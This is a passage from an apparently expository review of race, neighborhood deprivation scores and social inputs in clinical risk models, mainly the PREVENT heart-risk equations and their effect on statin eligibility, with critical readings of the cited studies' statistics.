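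Exponentiated gradient reduction fits a series of models during training, each time changing the weights to shrink any gap in error rates that exceeds a set tolerance. It then picks one of these models at random for each prediction, so two identical patients can get different results. Threshold optimization leaves the model unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each race, so the clinic must use a patient's race when making a decision.

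All three methods cut the racial gap in false positive rates to below five percentage points for most models. Threshold optimization left a gap of about 20 points for the neural network. The researchers think the network's predictions clustered too close to 0 or 1 for a new threshold to help. Some gaps closed because the false positive rate rose for white patients, and in some cases it rose for both races.

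Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on what a flag leads to. If staff read it as a sign that a patient is unreliable, fewer false alarms would spare many Black patients a damaging label. But Wang and colleagues intend flags to lead to reminder calls, counseling and help with transport. After reweighing, the best model also caught nearly the same share of dropouts in each race. Since the weights for white patients barely changed, the narrowing probably came mostly from catching fewer Black dropouts. Some Black patients about to leave treatment would then miss out on that help.

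## Heart-risk calculators: replacing race with a neighborhood deprivation score

Doctors use heart-risk calculators to estimate the chance that a person who feels well will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The inputs include age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Guidelines recommend drugs to lower cholesterol or blood pressure when the estimated risk is above a set level. Because this decision depends on the size of the estimate, calibration matters at least as much here as ranking patients by risk.

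The Pooled Cohort Equations became the standard American calculator in 2013. According to the review *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*, the developers pooled long-running studies with 20,338 white and 4,288 African American participants. They produced separate formulas for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For a nonsmoking 55-year-old man with healthy blood pressure and slightly raised cholesterol, the formula for Black men gave a risk of about 6% and the one for white men about 5%. Doctors used the white formulas for everyone else, which overestimated risk for Asian and Hispanic patients.

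### How PREVENT was built

The American Heart Association released the PREVENT equations in 2023. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, describe fitting them separately in 25 data sets and then pooling the results. The data sets included research cohorts and health system records, and covered 3,281,919 adults aged 30 to 79. Men and women have separate formulas, and neither includes race. The equations account for the chance that a patient dies of something else first, and they predict heart failure as well as heart attacks and strokes. They also include kidney function and statin use, which the older equations lacked.

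The researchers then tested the equations on another 3,330,085 people from 21 other data sets. The median C statistic was 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men. The median calibration slope was 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men, close to the ideal of 1, but a quarter of the data sets had slopes below 0.81.

Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026) report in *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* that only about 9% of the people whose data were used to develop PREVENT were Black. Because the sample included millions of people, that is still far more Black participants than the 4,288 used to develop the older equations.

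The Social Deprivation Index is one of three optional inputs, along with a urine test for kidney damage and a measure of average blood sugar. To use the index, a doctor enters the patient's ZIP code. When Khan and colleagues added all three inputs, the C statistic rose by 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men. The index accounts for only part of that small gain.

PREVENT removed race and added a neighborhood deprivation index, and it is easy to credit one change with the success of the other. Whether a calculator can drop race without losing accuracy is a separate question from whether the deprivation index makes this possible. The American Heart Association blurs the two in its list of frequently asked questions. It explains the absence of race by saying that PREVENT's clinical and social variables "holistically capture risk", and the social variable it names is the deprivation index. But it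 also says there that the calculator works without the index. If a doctor leaves the ZIP code blank, the patient's estimate uses neither race nor social data.

The distinction matters more now that guidelines rely on the calculator. The 2025 American guideline on high blood pressure uses a PREVENT risk threshold of 7.5% to decide which people with mildly raised pressure should start drugs at once. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the 2026 cholesterol guideline also makes PREVENT the first step in assessing risk, which changes who is offered a statin.

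### Removing race from the older equations

Comparing PREVENT with the Pooled Cohort Equations can't isolate the effect of race, because the two also differ in their inputs, outcomes and patients. Arnab Ghosh and colleagues published a cleaner test online in December 2023. They used REGARDS (Reasons for Geographic and Racial Differences in Stroke), a long-running study of Black and white Americans. Their sample was 11,638 people aged 45 to 79 who had no heart disease or stroke at the start and were followed for up to ten years.

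Ghosh and colleagues first refitted the older equations to these participants, with separate formulas by race and sex. They then refitted them with separate formulas by sex only. Finally they added social inputs to the race-free version. These are the C statistics:

| Group | Race-specific | Race-free | Race-free with social inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Black men | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
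| White women | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| White men | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

No figure differs by more than 0.01 between neighboring columns. Each has a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.05, so a small loss could have gone undetected. The comparison is more precise than those margins suggest, however, because all the equations were applied to the same people.

The Pooled Cohort Equations give each race its own weights for blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors, whereas the old heart failure score used fixed points for race. Dropping race from the equations could therefore have changed how Black patients ranked against one another by predicted risk, but their order barely changed.

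Removing race from the equations would affect calibration most visibly. Ghosh and colleagues used a statistical test to compare predicted and observed events and found no significant mismatch in any of the four groups, with any version of the equations. Such a test can miss a modest error when events are few, so the result supports removing race but is not conclusive.

The race-free equations already matched the race-specific ones before the researchers added social data, so there was almost no lost performance for those data to recover. For men, adding them led to a net decline in correct moves to a higher risk category. In MDedge's *No Impact of Race on Cardiovascular Risk Calculations*, Ghosh says that "we need to rethink the idea of race in cardiovascular risk prediction". The article also notes that the study's social measures may have missed some influences on heart disease.

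Xia, An and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health*, examined those influences in more detail. They combined four cohorts with 26,316 people, 43% of them Black, and recorded each person's education, income and employment as well as census-tract figures. About 60% of the participants came from REGARDS, so the study is only partly independent of Ghosh's result. It started from the Pooled Cohort Equations with race left in, so it tested whether social data add something to race, not whether they can replace it.

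Tract data alone did not raise the C statistic, but individual and tract data together raised it by 0.005 for Black participants. When the researchers started from a version of PREVENT that already included a deprivation index, adding individual data did not improve ranking. It slightly improved a measure of overall prediction error, by 0.19 percentage points for Black participants and 0.18 for white participants. Because these gains were nearly equal, any gap between the groups stayed about the same.

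Xia and colleagues also measured how well the tract figures matched participants' own circumstances, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores were 0.21 for income, 0.18 for education and 0.01 for unemployment. The unemployment score is low partly because only 2% of participants were unemployed, while the worst quarter of tracts counted as high-unemployment. Even so, a neighborhood score is a poor guide to an individual patient's circumstances.

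One partial exception is *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment*, which reports that a neighborhood deprivation index raised the C statistic by 0.022 for Black men, but not for Black women or white people. The confidence interval runs from 0.001 to 0.057, and the researchers tested many factors in four groups, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Adding every useful factor at once produced much larger gains, up to 0.068 in Black men. But the full set included medical factors such as a blood marker of inflammation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from social factors.

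### Where PREVENT underestimates Black patients' risk

*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, a 2025 study of more than 360,000 patients, directly compared the equations' performance across racial and ethnic groups. For heart attacks and strokes, the C statistic was 0.76 for both Black and white patients. The calibration slope for Black patients was 1.21, so a five-point difference in predicted risk between two groups of Black patients corresponds to an observed difference of about six points. The equations tend to understate differences in risk between Black patients, which is most likely to matter for those at highest risk.

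The error is much larger in young adults. *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (Gauen, Petito and colleagues, 2026) followed 161,202 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California aged 30 to 39, an age range that the older equations did not cover. PREVENT ranked Black members by risk as well as it ranked any other group, with a C statistic of 0.72 against 0.68 for white members. But it predicted only about half as many events as Black members had.

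The table below shows the ratio of predicted to observed risk, where 1 is a perfect match, and the share of each group living in the most deprived 30% of areas.

| Group | In the most deprived areas | Ratio, no deprivation index | Ratio, with the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 38% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 38% | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| White | 14% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 17% | 0.96 | 0.94 |

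Black and Hispanic members lived in equally deprived areas, but Black members had cardiovascular events more than twice as often, a difference that a deprivation index cannot capture. Using the index raised risk estimates for everyone in poor ZIP codes, which slightly reduced the underestimate for Black members and increased the overestimate for Hispanic members. Giving the index more weight would have made both changes larger.

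Gauen and colleagues suggest that an area score misses individual disadvantage and may not capture everything that race stands in for. They also mention differences in medical practice and in how clinicians record events. Selection is another possibility, because about three-quarters of members in their twenties and thirties lacked a usable value for at least one input, and doctors may order cholesterol tests mainly for young people they are worried about.

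Black members had about two events per 1,000 people each year, or a ten-year risk of about 2%, which is about double the predicted 1%. Both figures are far below the 7.5% threshold for blood pressure drugs, so a corrected estimate would not change treatment for most of these patients, though it could matter for someone with several other risk factors.

The false negative rates point the other way. At a threshold of 3.5%, PREVENT missed about 75% of the Black members who had an event, and up to 86% in the other groups. Black members had the lowest false negative rate although theirs was the only group whose risk the equations badly underestimated, because more of them had predictions high enough to cross the line. Someone who looked only at missed cases would conclude that the calculator favored Black patients. (The paper's false positive rates are no help here. It implies that at least half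 of the people without events crossed the threshold, which contradicts its own figures on how many flagged patients had events.)

### Large tests in health records

Health systems will mostly run PREVENT on ordinary medical records, which are less complete than research cohort data. In the conference abstract *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested PREVENT on 554,675 adults in Truveta, a platform that combines records from many American health systems. They compared the published equations with a version refitted to the Truveta patients and then with a refitted version that included social inputs.

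The social inputs had little effect on discrimination or calibration in any subgroup, and the changes did not consistently go in one direction. With half a million patients, an important gain would have been hard to miss. The researchers conclude that the original equations are fair and that neither refitting them nor adding social data improves them much.

Their evidence on fairness is less clear-cut than that conclusion. At the 95th percentile of predicted risk, 10.3% of white patients and 6.6% of Asian patients had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The rate was 14.2% for patients with a college education and 10.7% for those without one. The Black-white gap is not among the largest reported in the abstract. The education gap runs against the usual pattern, in which people with less schooling have more heart disease. One explanation is that the records capture events better for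 patients with steady access to care. If so, the outcome labels are somewhat biased, which would have made it hard to show a benefit from social inputs.

*Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) covered 406,230 patients in Duke University's health system in North Carolina, 26% of them Black. The main problem was missing tests. Only 127,151 patients had complete records, and the researchers filled each gap in the others with the median value for patients of the same race and sex.

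| Duke patients | C statistic, men | C statistic, women |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records only | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Including filled-in records | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The equations ranked patients by risk almost as well in the larger group, but underestimated their risk more. If a patient's high cholesterol has not been measured, the patient gets a typical value and so a typical risk estimate. Filling in missing values this way also lets race affect the estimates. PREVENT has no race input, but two patients without a cholesterol test who differ only in race can get different estimates.

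People with poor access to care have fewer tests, so missing tests also reflect social conditions. *The coverage gap in PREVENT*, a 2026 commentary, reports that calibration in the Duke data was worst for patients on Medicaid and patients from the most deprived areas. If the error comes from missing blood tests, a deprivation score based on ZIP code can correct it only on average, and it will also raise the estimates of neighbors whose tests are complete and whose estimates were already right.

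Hong and colleagues also refitted the model to Duke's own patients and recalibrated its scores, which modestly improved calibration. In comments published by AJMC, they advise health systems to check calibration in each subgroup before using PREVENT, especially where a fixed threshold decides treatment. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) gives similar advice after a test in several other health care populations.

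### Unemployment and heart deaths in Baltimore

In a much smaller study, Downie and colleagues looked at individual social factors using data from HANDLS (Healthy Aging in Neighborhoods of Diversity across the Life Span), which recruited Black and white Baltimore residents aged 30 to 64 and deliberately included people above and below a poverty line. Of the 1,998 people in the analysis, 56% were Black, 39% were poor and 48% smoked. Over ten years, 55 of them died of cardiovascular disease.

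| Group | Deaths | Pooled Cohort Equations, AUROC | PREVENT, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 55 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Black participants | 37 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| White participants | 18 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

PREVENT ranked Black participants by risk more accurately than the older equations, which have a separate formula for Black patients. This is encouraging for a race-free calculator, but the comparison favored PREVENT because the deaths included those from heart failure, which the older equations were not designed to predict, and because PREVENT also uses kidney function.

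The researchers had no ZIP codes, so they could not test the deprivation index. Instead, they used each person's poverty status, schooling, home ownership and employment. All four were linked to cardiovascular death after adjustment for age and sex, but only unemployment was still linked to it after adjustment for PREVENT's estimate. At the same predicted risk, unemployed people died of cardiovascular disease at 3.4 times the rate of employed people (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.4).

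Adding unemployment to PREVENT raised the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.79, and the gain was not statistically significant. Among those with employment data, 40 of the 53 people who died (75%) were unemployed, compared with about 39% of the rest. Unemployment alone would have an AUROC of about 0.68, not far below that of the Pooled Cohort Equations, but part of its predictive power probably comes from unemployed people smoking more, and PREVENT already includes smoking.

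The study had too few deaths to rule out a useful gain. An increase of 0.03 would be several times what PREVENT's three optional inputs achieved together. But it would not obviously narrow a racial gap. The AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.79 for Black participants and from 0.75 to 0.79 for white participants, and the result for white participants is based on 16 deaths.

Unemployment may also partly measure poor health rather than social disadvantage, since about half of the unemployed participants were out of work because of disability or poor health. Someone too ill to hold a job is at higher risk for reasons that cholesterol and blood pressure may not reflect. Downie and colleagues had too few deaths to analyze people who could not find work separately from those too sick to work. They also excluded 1,496 people with missing data, who were poorer, more often Black and more likely to die of cardiovascular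 disease. Because they counted only deaths, they could not check PREVENT's calibration.

### A model that kept race

In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania argued for keeping race in a risk calculator. They built a model from the records of 6,940 patients, 59% of them Black. These drugs can cause heart attacks and strokes in young people, and PREVENT's development data included few people who use them. Within three years, 35.9% of the Black patients and 20.7% of the white patients had heart disease, a stroke or heart failure.

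The simplified model uses age, smoking, blood pressure, heart medication, type of drug and whether the patient is Black. Its C statistic is 0.73. Harris and colleagues calculate that without the race term, the model would underestimate risk by about 3 percentage points for a typical Black patient, and by more for Black patients at higher risk. They call this a bias against the group with the most disease.

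That figure assumes that someone deletes the race term and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. A developer who dropped race would refit the model, and the other terms would account for some of the difference. Even if refitting changed only the baseline risk, that risk would rise, since most of the patients are Black. By a rough calculation, Black patients' estimates would then be about 1 point too low and everyone else's about 1.5 points too high. The error would be a third of the size and would change few treatment decisions.

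The race term is also weak. In the full model it raises the odds of an event by 11%, but the confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 27% increase, so the data are compatible with no effect. Most of the 15-point difference between Black and white patients comes from the other inputs, of which age is the strongest.

Harris and colleagues did not test whether a social input could replace race. They rejected the deprivation index because area averages can mislead about individuals, and their model had no individual social data to use instead. They also left out cholesterol, kidney function and blood sugar because too many patients lacked those tests. PREVENT requires the first two and makes the third optional. Race may have kept some weight in the Pennsylvania model because it stood in for the missing blood tests. If so, the remedy would be to add medical data rather than a neighborhood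 score.

The study's event rates are also too high because it included patients who had an event within three years and patients who were still visiting the health system after that, but excluded those who left without an event. If Black and white patients left at different rates, the gap in their event rates would be distorted as well.

Britain's main heart-risk calculator, QRISK, uses both the patient's ethnicity and a deprivation score for their postcode, which is based on unemployment, overcrowding, and car and home ownership. Tillin, Hughes and colleagues (2013), in *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease*, tested an earlier version, QRISK2, on white European, South Asian and African Caribbean people in west London. The current version gives Black Caribbean and Black African patients a lower risk than white patients whose other answers are the same, whereas the Pooled Cohort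 Equations often gave Black Americans a higher one. A biological effect of being Black would be unlikely to change direction between countries. But QRISK still includes ethnicity terms after accounting for deprivation, so in Britain, too, a postcode score does not capture everything that ethnicity does.

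## Statin eligibility after race was removed from the calculator

A new risk calculator can change who gets a statin without any change in patients' health. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, which covered 50,123 people aged 40 to 75 who visited Vanderbilt University Medical Center's primary care clinics in Nashville in 2023. They excluded people who need a statin regardless of their estimated risk, such as those with diabetes, and people who cannot take one. Of the remaining patients, 81% were white and 11% were Black.

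Earlier projections used public national survey data and could not include the deprivation index. With Vanderbilt's records, the researchers could include it for 99.6% of patients.

### Who lost eligibility

Switching from the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT lowered the mean estimated ten-year risk from 7.5% to 3.6%. It fell from 8.5% to 3.8% for Black patients and from 7.5% to 3.6% for white patients, which narrowed the gap between them from 1.0 to 0.2 percentage points.

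Wright and colleagues counted eligible patients among the 36,430 who were not already taking a statin. At the usual threshold of 7.5%, the number fell 78.2%, from 9,541 to 2,079. Among Black patients it fell 81.2%. Most of the drop has little to do with race, because PREVENT gives nearly everyone a lower risk estimate.

Some cardiologists, including PREVENT's lead developer, had proposed lowering the threshold to between 3% and 5% to make up for the lower estimates. At 3%, eligibility rose by 27.5% overall and by 32.7% for white patients, but fell by 4.7% for Black patients.

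Lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 3% widened the gap between Black patients and patients overall, but less than doubled it. At 7.5%, the number of eligible Black patients fell to 18.8% of its old level, compared with 21.8% for all patients, which is about 14% lower. At 3%, the figures were 95.3% and 127.5%, about 25% lower. Measured in percentage points, the gap grew about tenfold, from 3 to 32, but much of that increase arises because percentage changes bunch together near −100% when almost everyone loses eligibility.

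### What the deprivation index did

Including the ZIP code-based index lowered predicted risk only in patients who were not Black. Without a ZIP code, PREVENT estimates risk roughly as if each person lived in an average area. Adding the ZIP code lowers the estimate for people in better-off areas and raises it for people in poorer ones. Vanderbilt's white patients probably lived mostly in better-off areas, while its Black patients lived in a wider mix of areas.

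The index therefore made the drop in estimates less unequal by lowering other patients' estimates further. It did not raise Black patients' estimates on average, so it is unlikely to have restored many of their lost statin recommendations. Black patients' estimates still fell the most with the index included.

*Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* (Reddy, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) cites a Michigan analysis in which ZIP codes alone put 49% of the population in the wrong municipality.

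The effect of the index is hard to isolate because about two-thirds of the Vanderbilt patients had estimates from the full version of PREVENT, which can also use blood sugar and a urine test. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It covers 6,098 people in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which enrolled adults aged 45 to 84 at six American medical centers between 2000 and 2002. With the old equations and threshold, 55.2% of participants qualified for a statin. With PREVENT and a 5% threshold, 54.0% qualified under the basic version and 50.4% under the full one. The three optional inputs together accounted for most of the fall, but the index may have contributed little of it. Researchers could measure the index's effect by running PREVENT with and without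 the ZIP code, keeping everything else the same, and counting how many people of each race cross the threshold.

### Which guidelines use PREVENT

By late 2026, two guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology had adopted PREVENT. Reddy and colleagues identify the 2025 blood pressure guideline as the first. The cholesterol guideline followed in March 2026 and, according to the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026), replaced the 2018 version. Khan and Eaton list the new guideline's thresholds.

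| Guideline | PREVENT estimate | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, 2025 | Ten-year risk of any cardiovascular disease, 7.5% or more | Start drugs for mildly raised pressure |
| Cholesterol, 2026 | Ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, 5% or more | Start a statin |
| Cholesterol, 2026 | Same risk, 3% to just under 5% | A statin is reasonable after discussion |
| Cholesterol, 2026 | Same risk under 3%, but 30-year risk 10% or more, ages 30 to 59 | A statin is reasonable |

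A statin is also reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 in the last row's low-risk group if their LDL cholesterol is between 160 and 189. The 7.5% threshold in the blood pressure guideline is not comparable to the old statin threshold, because it applies to the risk of heart failure as well as heart attacks and strokes.

Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), a condensed version of the cholesterol guideline, gives two reasons for the lower thresholds. PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than the old calculator's, so a 3% threshold selects about as many adults for a discussion of statins as the old 5% threshold did. Trials also found that statins do more good than harm in people with a ten-year event rate of 3% or more.

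The Vanderbilt study predates this guideline. Its 7.5% threshold was never adopted as the rule for statins, and its 3% threshold is now the point at which a doctor and patient should start discussing a statin. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) applied the guideline's thresholds to 24,199 adults from a national health survey, counting everyone who already took a statin or qualified for one for any reason.

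| Share taking or qualifying for a statin | Black adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|
| Old equations, 7.5% threshold | 47.7% | 44.6% |
| PREVENT, 5% threshold | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| Old equations, 5% threshold | about 52% | about 50% |
| PREVENT, 3% threshold and other new routes | about 58% | about 62% |

The last two rows are calculated from the sizes and racial make-up of the groups in the paper. Under the old rules, Black adults were more likely than white adults to qualify. Under the new rules, they are about equally likely to qualify at the stricter threshold and less likely at the looser one. These shares are not adjusted for age. Black Americans are younger on average, which lowers their share under any rule.

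The looser threshold makes 20.8 million more adults eligible for statins, mostly through the 30-year risk estimate. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports an increase of nearly 25 million from another analysis.

Diao and colleagues used the basic version of PREVENT, without the deprivation index. They found that changes in eligibility did not differ meaningfully by income, education or insurance. Since the losses of eligibility were concentrated among Black adults rather than low-income adults, a deprivation score would be a poor way to reverse them.

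### Correction or undertreatment

The loss of eligibility may be a correction, because the old equations overestimated risk in many modern populations, so some people qualified for a daily drug they had little to gain from. Statins can cause muscle problems and diabetes. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate that 78 people have to take a statin to prevent one cardiovascular event.

The MESA results support this reading. With the old equations, participants had 50% to 64% of the predicted heart attacks and strokes in each risk category. With PREVENT, they had 81% to 115%, and Black participants had 94% to 111%. The share of Black participants who qualified for a statin fell from 65.2% to 55.1% under PREVENT, the largest drop of any group. If PREVENT's estimates are right, many of those who lost eligibility had qualified only because the old equations overestimated their risk.

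Wright and colleagues also cite a less favorable 2025 study of the same cohort, in which Murphy's group found that PREVENT reduced the overestimation overall but underestimated risk in white, Black and Hispanic people. PREVENT also underestimated risk somewhat in the 2026 analysis, where participants with predicted risks between 5% and 10% had 15% more events than predicted.

MESA may also make PREVENT look more accurate than it is. The developers built the equations partly from MESA participants' data. Many participants started taking statins during the study, which would have prevented some events, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one.

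Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, compared estimated and actual cardiovascular risk in 193,885 Kaiser Permanente patients in Southern California. Among patients who never filled a statin prescription during the study, those with an average PREVENT estimate of 8.6% had an actual event rate of 13.5%. The older pooled cohort equations (PCE) were more accurate, as patients with an average PCE estimate of 8.6% had an actual rate of 8.3%.

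This comparison probably makes PREVENT look worse than it is. A man who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to start a statin, so he usually counted as untreated, while a man who stayed well for nine years and then filled one prescription counted as treated. This puts too many early heart attacks in the untreated group. Some underestimation may remain after correcting for this, but 13.5% is probably too high.

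Differences in age could explain some of the conflicting results for Black patients. PREVENT predicted only about half the events among Black Kaiser members in their thirties, as the previous section described, whereas MESA's participants were 45 or older. PREVENT's 30-year estimates may also be too low. I.M. Matters' *PREVENT equations appear superior for predicting short-term CVD risk in young adults* (2025) reports a study in which these estimates were 63% of the observed risk, while an older equation from the Framingham Heart Study was nearly accurate. A low 30-year estimate could keep someone from getting a statin even under the looser threshold.

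The Vanderbilt study shows only who would lose or gain a statin recommendation. It cannot settle the question because it did not follow patients to see who had a heart attack.

### When a changed estimate matters

A changed estimate affects treatment only if it crosses a threshold, as in the earlier diabetes example. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* to calculate what a group gains or loses when a model drops race.

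They give treatment a benefit of 1 if the patient would otherwise get the disease and 0 if not. Treatment also has a cost, *c*, for everyone who gets it, which includes side effects and inconvenience as well as money. For a patient with risk *r*, the expected gain from treatment is therefore *r* − *c*. At the right threshold, *t*, the gain is zero, so *c* must equal *t*:

expected gain from treatment = *r* − *t*

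If the threshold is 7.5%, treating a patient with an 8% risk gains only 0.005, and wrongly leaving that patient untreated loses the same amount. The loss is 25 times as large for a patient with a 20% risk. A group's net benefit is the sum of the gains for everyone the model selects, divided by the number of people in the group.

Coots and colleagues tested how removing race affects statin recommendations. They took the old equations' risk estimates as correct and averaged over race to get race-free estimates for the same people. The race-free estimates were clearly too low for Black people, but 98% of all patients got the same recommendation either way, and the rest had risks near the treatment threshold. Using race raised net benefit by only 2 per 10,000 people, from 388. This is equivalent to finding and treating two more people in every 10,000 who would have had a heart attack or stroke,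 with no additional unnecessary treatment. Black people gained the most, but no racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases in the study.

This is a better test of a calculator than a gap in eligibility, which counts a patient who lost a valuable treatment the same as one who lost a nearly worthless one. But the result for statins does not apply directly to PREVENT, because Coots and colleagues assumed the old equations were accurate and removed race without changing anything else. PREVENT also changed the other inputs and lowered almost everyone's estimate, so it changed far more recommendations.

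The MESA data allow a rough estimate of the real switch's effect. Under the new rules, 506 participants lost a statin recommendation, and 25 of them (4.9%) had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Another 215 gained one, and 12 of them (5.6%) had an event. If statins are worthwhile only at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, the people who lost a recommendation would have gained almost nothing from a statin, and the switch slightly improved net benefit, by about 2 per 10,000. If statins are worthwhile from 3%, as the trials suggest, the switch reduced net benefit by about 7 per 10,000. Both estimates rest on few events and don't account for the statins that participants took during the study.

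The answer depends partly on whether doctors offer statins to patients whose risk is between 3% and 5%, as the guideline allows. It may also differ by race. Black participants made up 27% of the cohort but about 58% of the net loss in recommendations, and the calculation above combines all participants. Repeating the calculation for Black participants alone would show whether they lost useful treatment or only a recommendation they did not need. Wright and colleagues also note that eligible Black patients already take statins less often than eligible white patients, a gap that a better calculator would not close.

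Under this framework, using race matters more when treatment is scarce. If a health system could give statins only to the quarter of people at highest risk, the threshold would be about 12%, well above the risk at which treatment starts to help, so patients near it would have a lot to gain. Coots and colleagues found that using race here raised net benefit for Black people by about 80 per 10,000, from about 533. Statins are cheap and plentiful, so this finding is more relevant to scarce treatments such as organ transplants.

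Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, argue that net benefit is still too simple, partly because it cannot represent a patient's aversion to risk. They built a fuller model of the decisions and outcomes around UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to use a catheter to test a feverish young child for a urinary infection. Its developers had replaced race with the child's history of infections and how long the fever had lasted. The new version detected infections in Black and non-Black children at more equal rates, but Anderson and colleagues found no significant change in the racial gap in expected outcomes.

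That null result is weak. The estimated gap shrank by more than half, from 0.015 to 0.007 on a scale where the average outcome was about 0.95. This change is about three times its reported standard deviation, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's p-value of 0.44. The researchers also valued each outcome by what an insurer or patient would pay, so pain from a catheter counts only if it costs money.

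## Social factors compared with race as inputs: cancer, COVID-19 and emergency admissions

To test whether social inputs can replace race, researchers need four versions of the same model: one with neither, one with race, one with social inputs and one with both. Ghosh and colleagues built most of these versions for heart risk, but removing race reduced accuracy so little that social inputs had almost no loss to make up. Four smaller studies of other conditions began with larger racial differences, though only the COVID-19 study included all four versions.

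| Predicted outcome | Black patients who had it | White patients who had it | Versions built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart complications within two years of a breast cancer diagnosis | 19.2% | 9.9% | Race; race and social inputs |
| Hospital stay after a positive COVID-19 test | 38.4% | 27.8% | All four |
| Return of colorectal cancer within three years | 13.8% | 9.5% | Neither; race |
| Admission from the emergency department | 28.6% | 43.4% | Neither; race |

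Adding race to a model mainly moves each group's predictions toward that group's recorded outcome rate. This will tend to raise Black patients' estimates for the cancer and COVID-19 outcomes and lower them for emergency admission.

### Social inputs added to race

Heart disease is the leading cause of death among breast cancer patients over 50. In *Social Determinants of Health Data Improve the Prediction of Cardiac Outcomes*, Stabellini, Cullen and colleagues (2023) studied 4,309 women treated at a cancer center in northeast Ohio. They predicted heart failure, blocked heart arteries, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and stroke. Their social data came from LexisNexis, a company that compiles public and private records, and covered income, property, changes of address, college attendance, distance to the closest relatives and neighborhood crime.

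The researchers hoped to repeat the heart failure result of Segar and colleagues, in which social data, by their account, raised the C statistic for Black patients from 0.72 to 0.77. They fitted XGBoost models to all the women, with race as an input, and then fitted separate models for Black and white women.

| Patients | C statistic without social inputs | C statistic with social inputs |
|---|---|---|
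| All 4,309 women | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 765 Black women | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3,321 white women | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Stabellini and colleagues write that social data "significantly improved the predictive performance" for Black patients, but they report no test of the difference. The 95% confidence intervals for the C statistic overlap almost entirely, at 0.72 to 0.76 without social data and 0.73 to 0.78 with them. Two models tested on the same people can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, but these intervals also look much too narrow. The researchers kept a fifth of the data for the final test, which would include about 150 Black women and 30 heart complications. A C statistic from a group that small has a margin of error of about 0.11, not 0.02. The published intervals probably measure how much the average varied when the researchers repeatedly re-split the same women. The gain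 of 0.01 could easily be chance, and even if it is real, Black women's C statistic is still 0.04 below white women's.

The larger gain for all the women together, 0.03, may have little to do with social data. The software chose very different settings for the two models. Without social data it built 2,050 trees, each up to nine levels deep, and with social data it built 50 trees with a single split each. Thousands of deep trees fitted to about 2,600 women can overfit, so the simpler settings might have produced a better model even with the clinical inputs alone.

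Another problem is that LexisNexis supplied the most current social records, not those from the time of diagnosis. If a woman sold her house because heart failure had forced her to stop working, the sale could count as a predictor of the heart failure.

### Social inputs in place of race

Howell, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Race Versus Social Determinants of Health in COVID-19 Hospitalization Prediction*, compared race with social factors as inputs, which the breast cancer study could not do. They used the records of 2,745 patients at an academic medical center in Alabama who were aged 35 or over and tested positive in 2020. Of these patients, 47% were Black. The outcome was a new hospital admission within 14 days of the positive test. The clinical inputs were age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure, blood sugar, HDL cholesterol and triglycerides. The social inputs were marital status,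 insurance, and the Social Vulnerability Index of the patient's census tract, how rural the tract was, and whether it was officially short of health professionals.

The researchers fitted logistic regressions and tested each tenth of the patients on a model built from the other nine tenths.

| Inputs | C statistic | Patients misclassified | Odds ratio for Black race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 0.767 | 26.0% | |
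| Clinical and race | 0.777 | 25.8% | 2.10 |
| Clinical and social | 0.809 | 24.5% | |
| Clinical, social and race | 0.811 | 24.3% | 1.28 |
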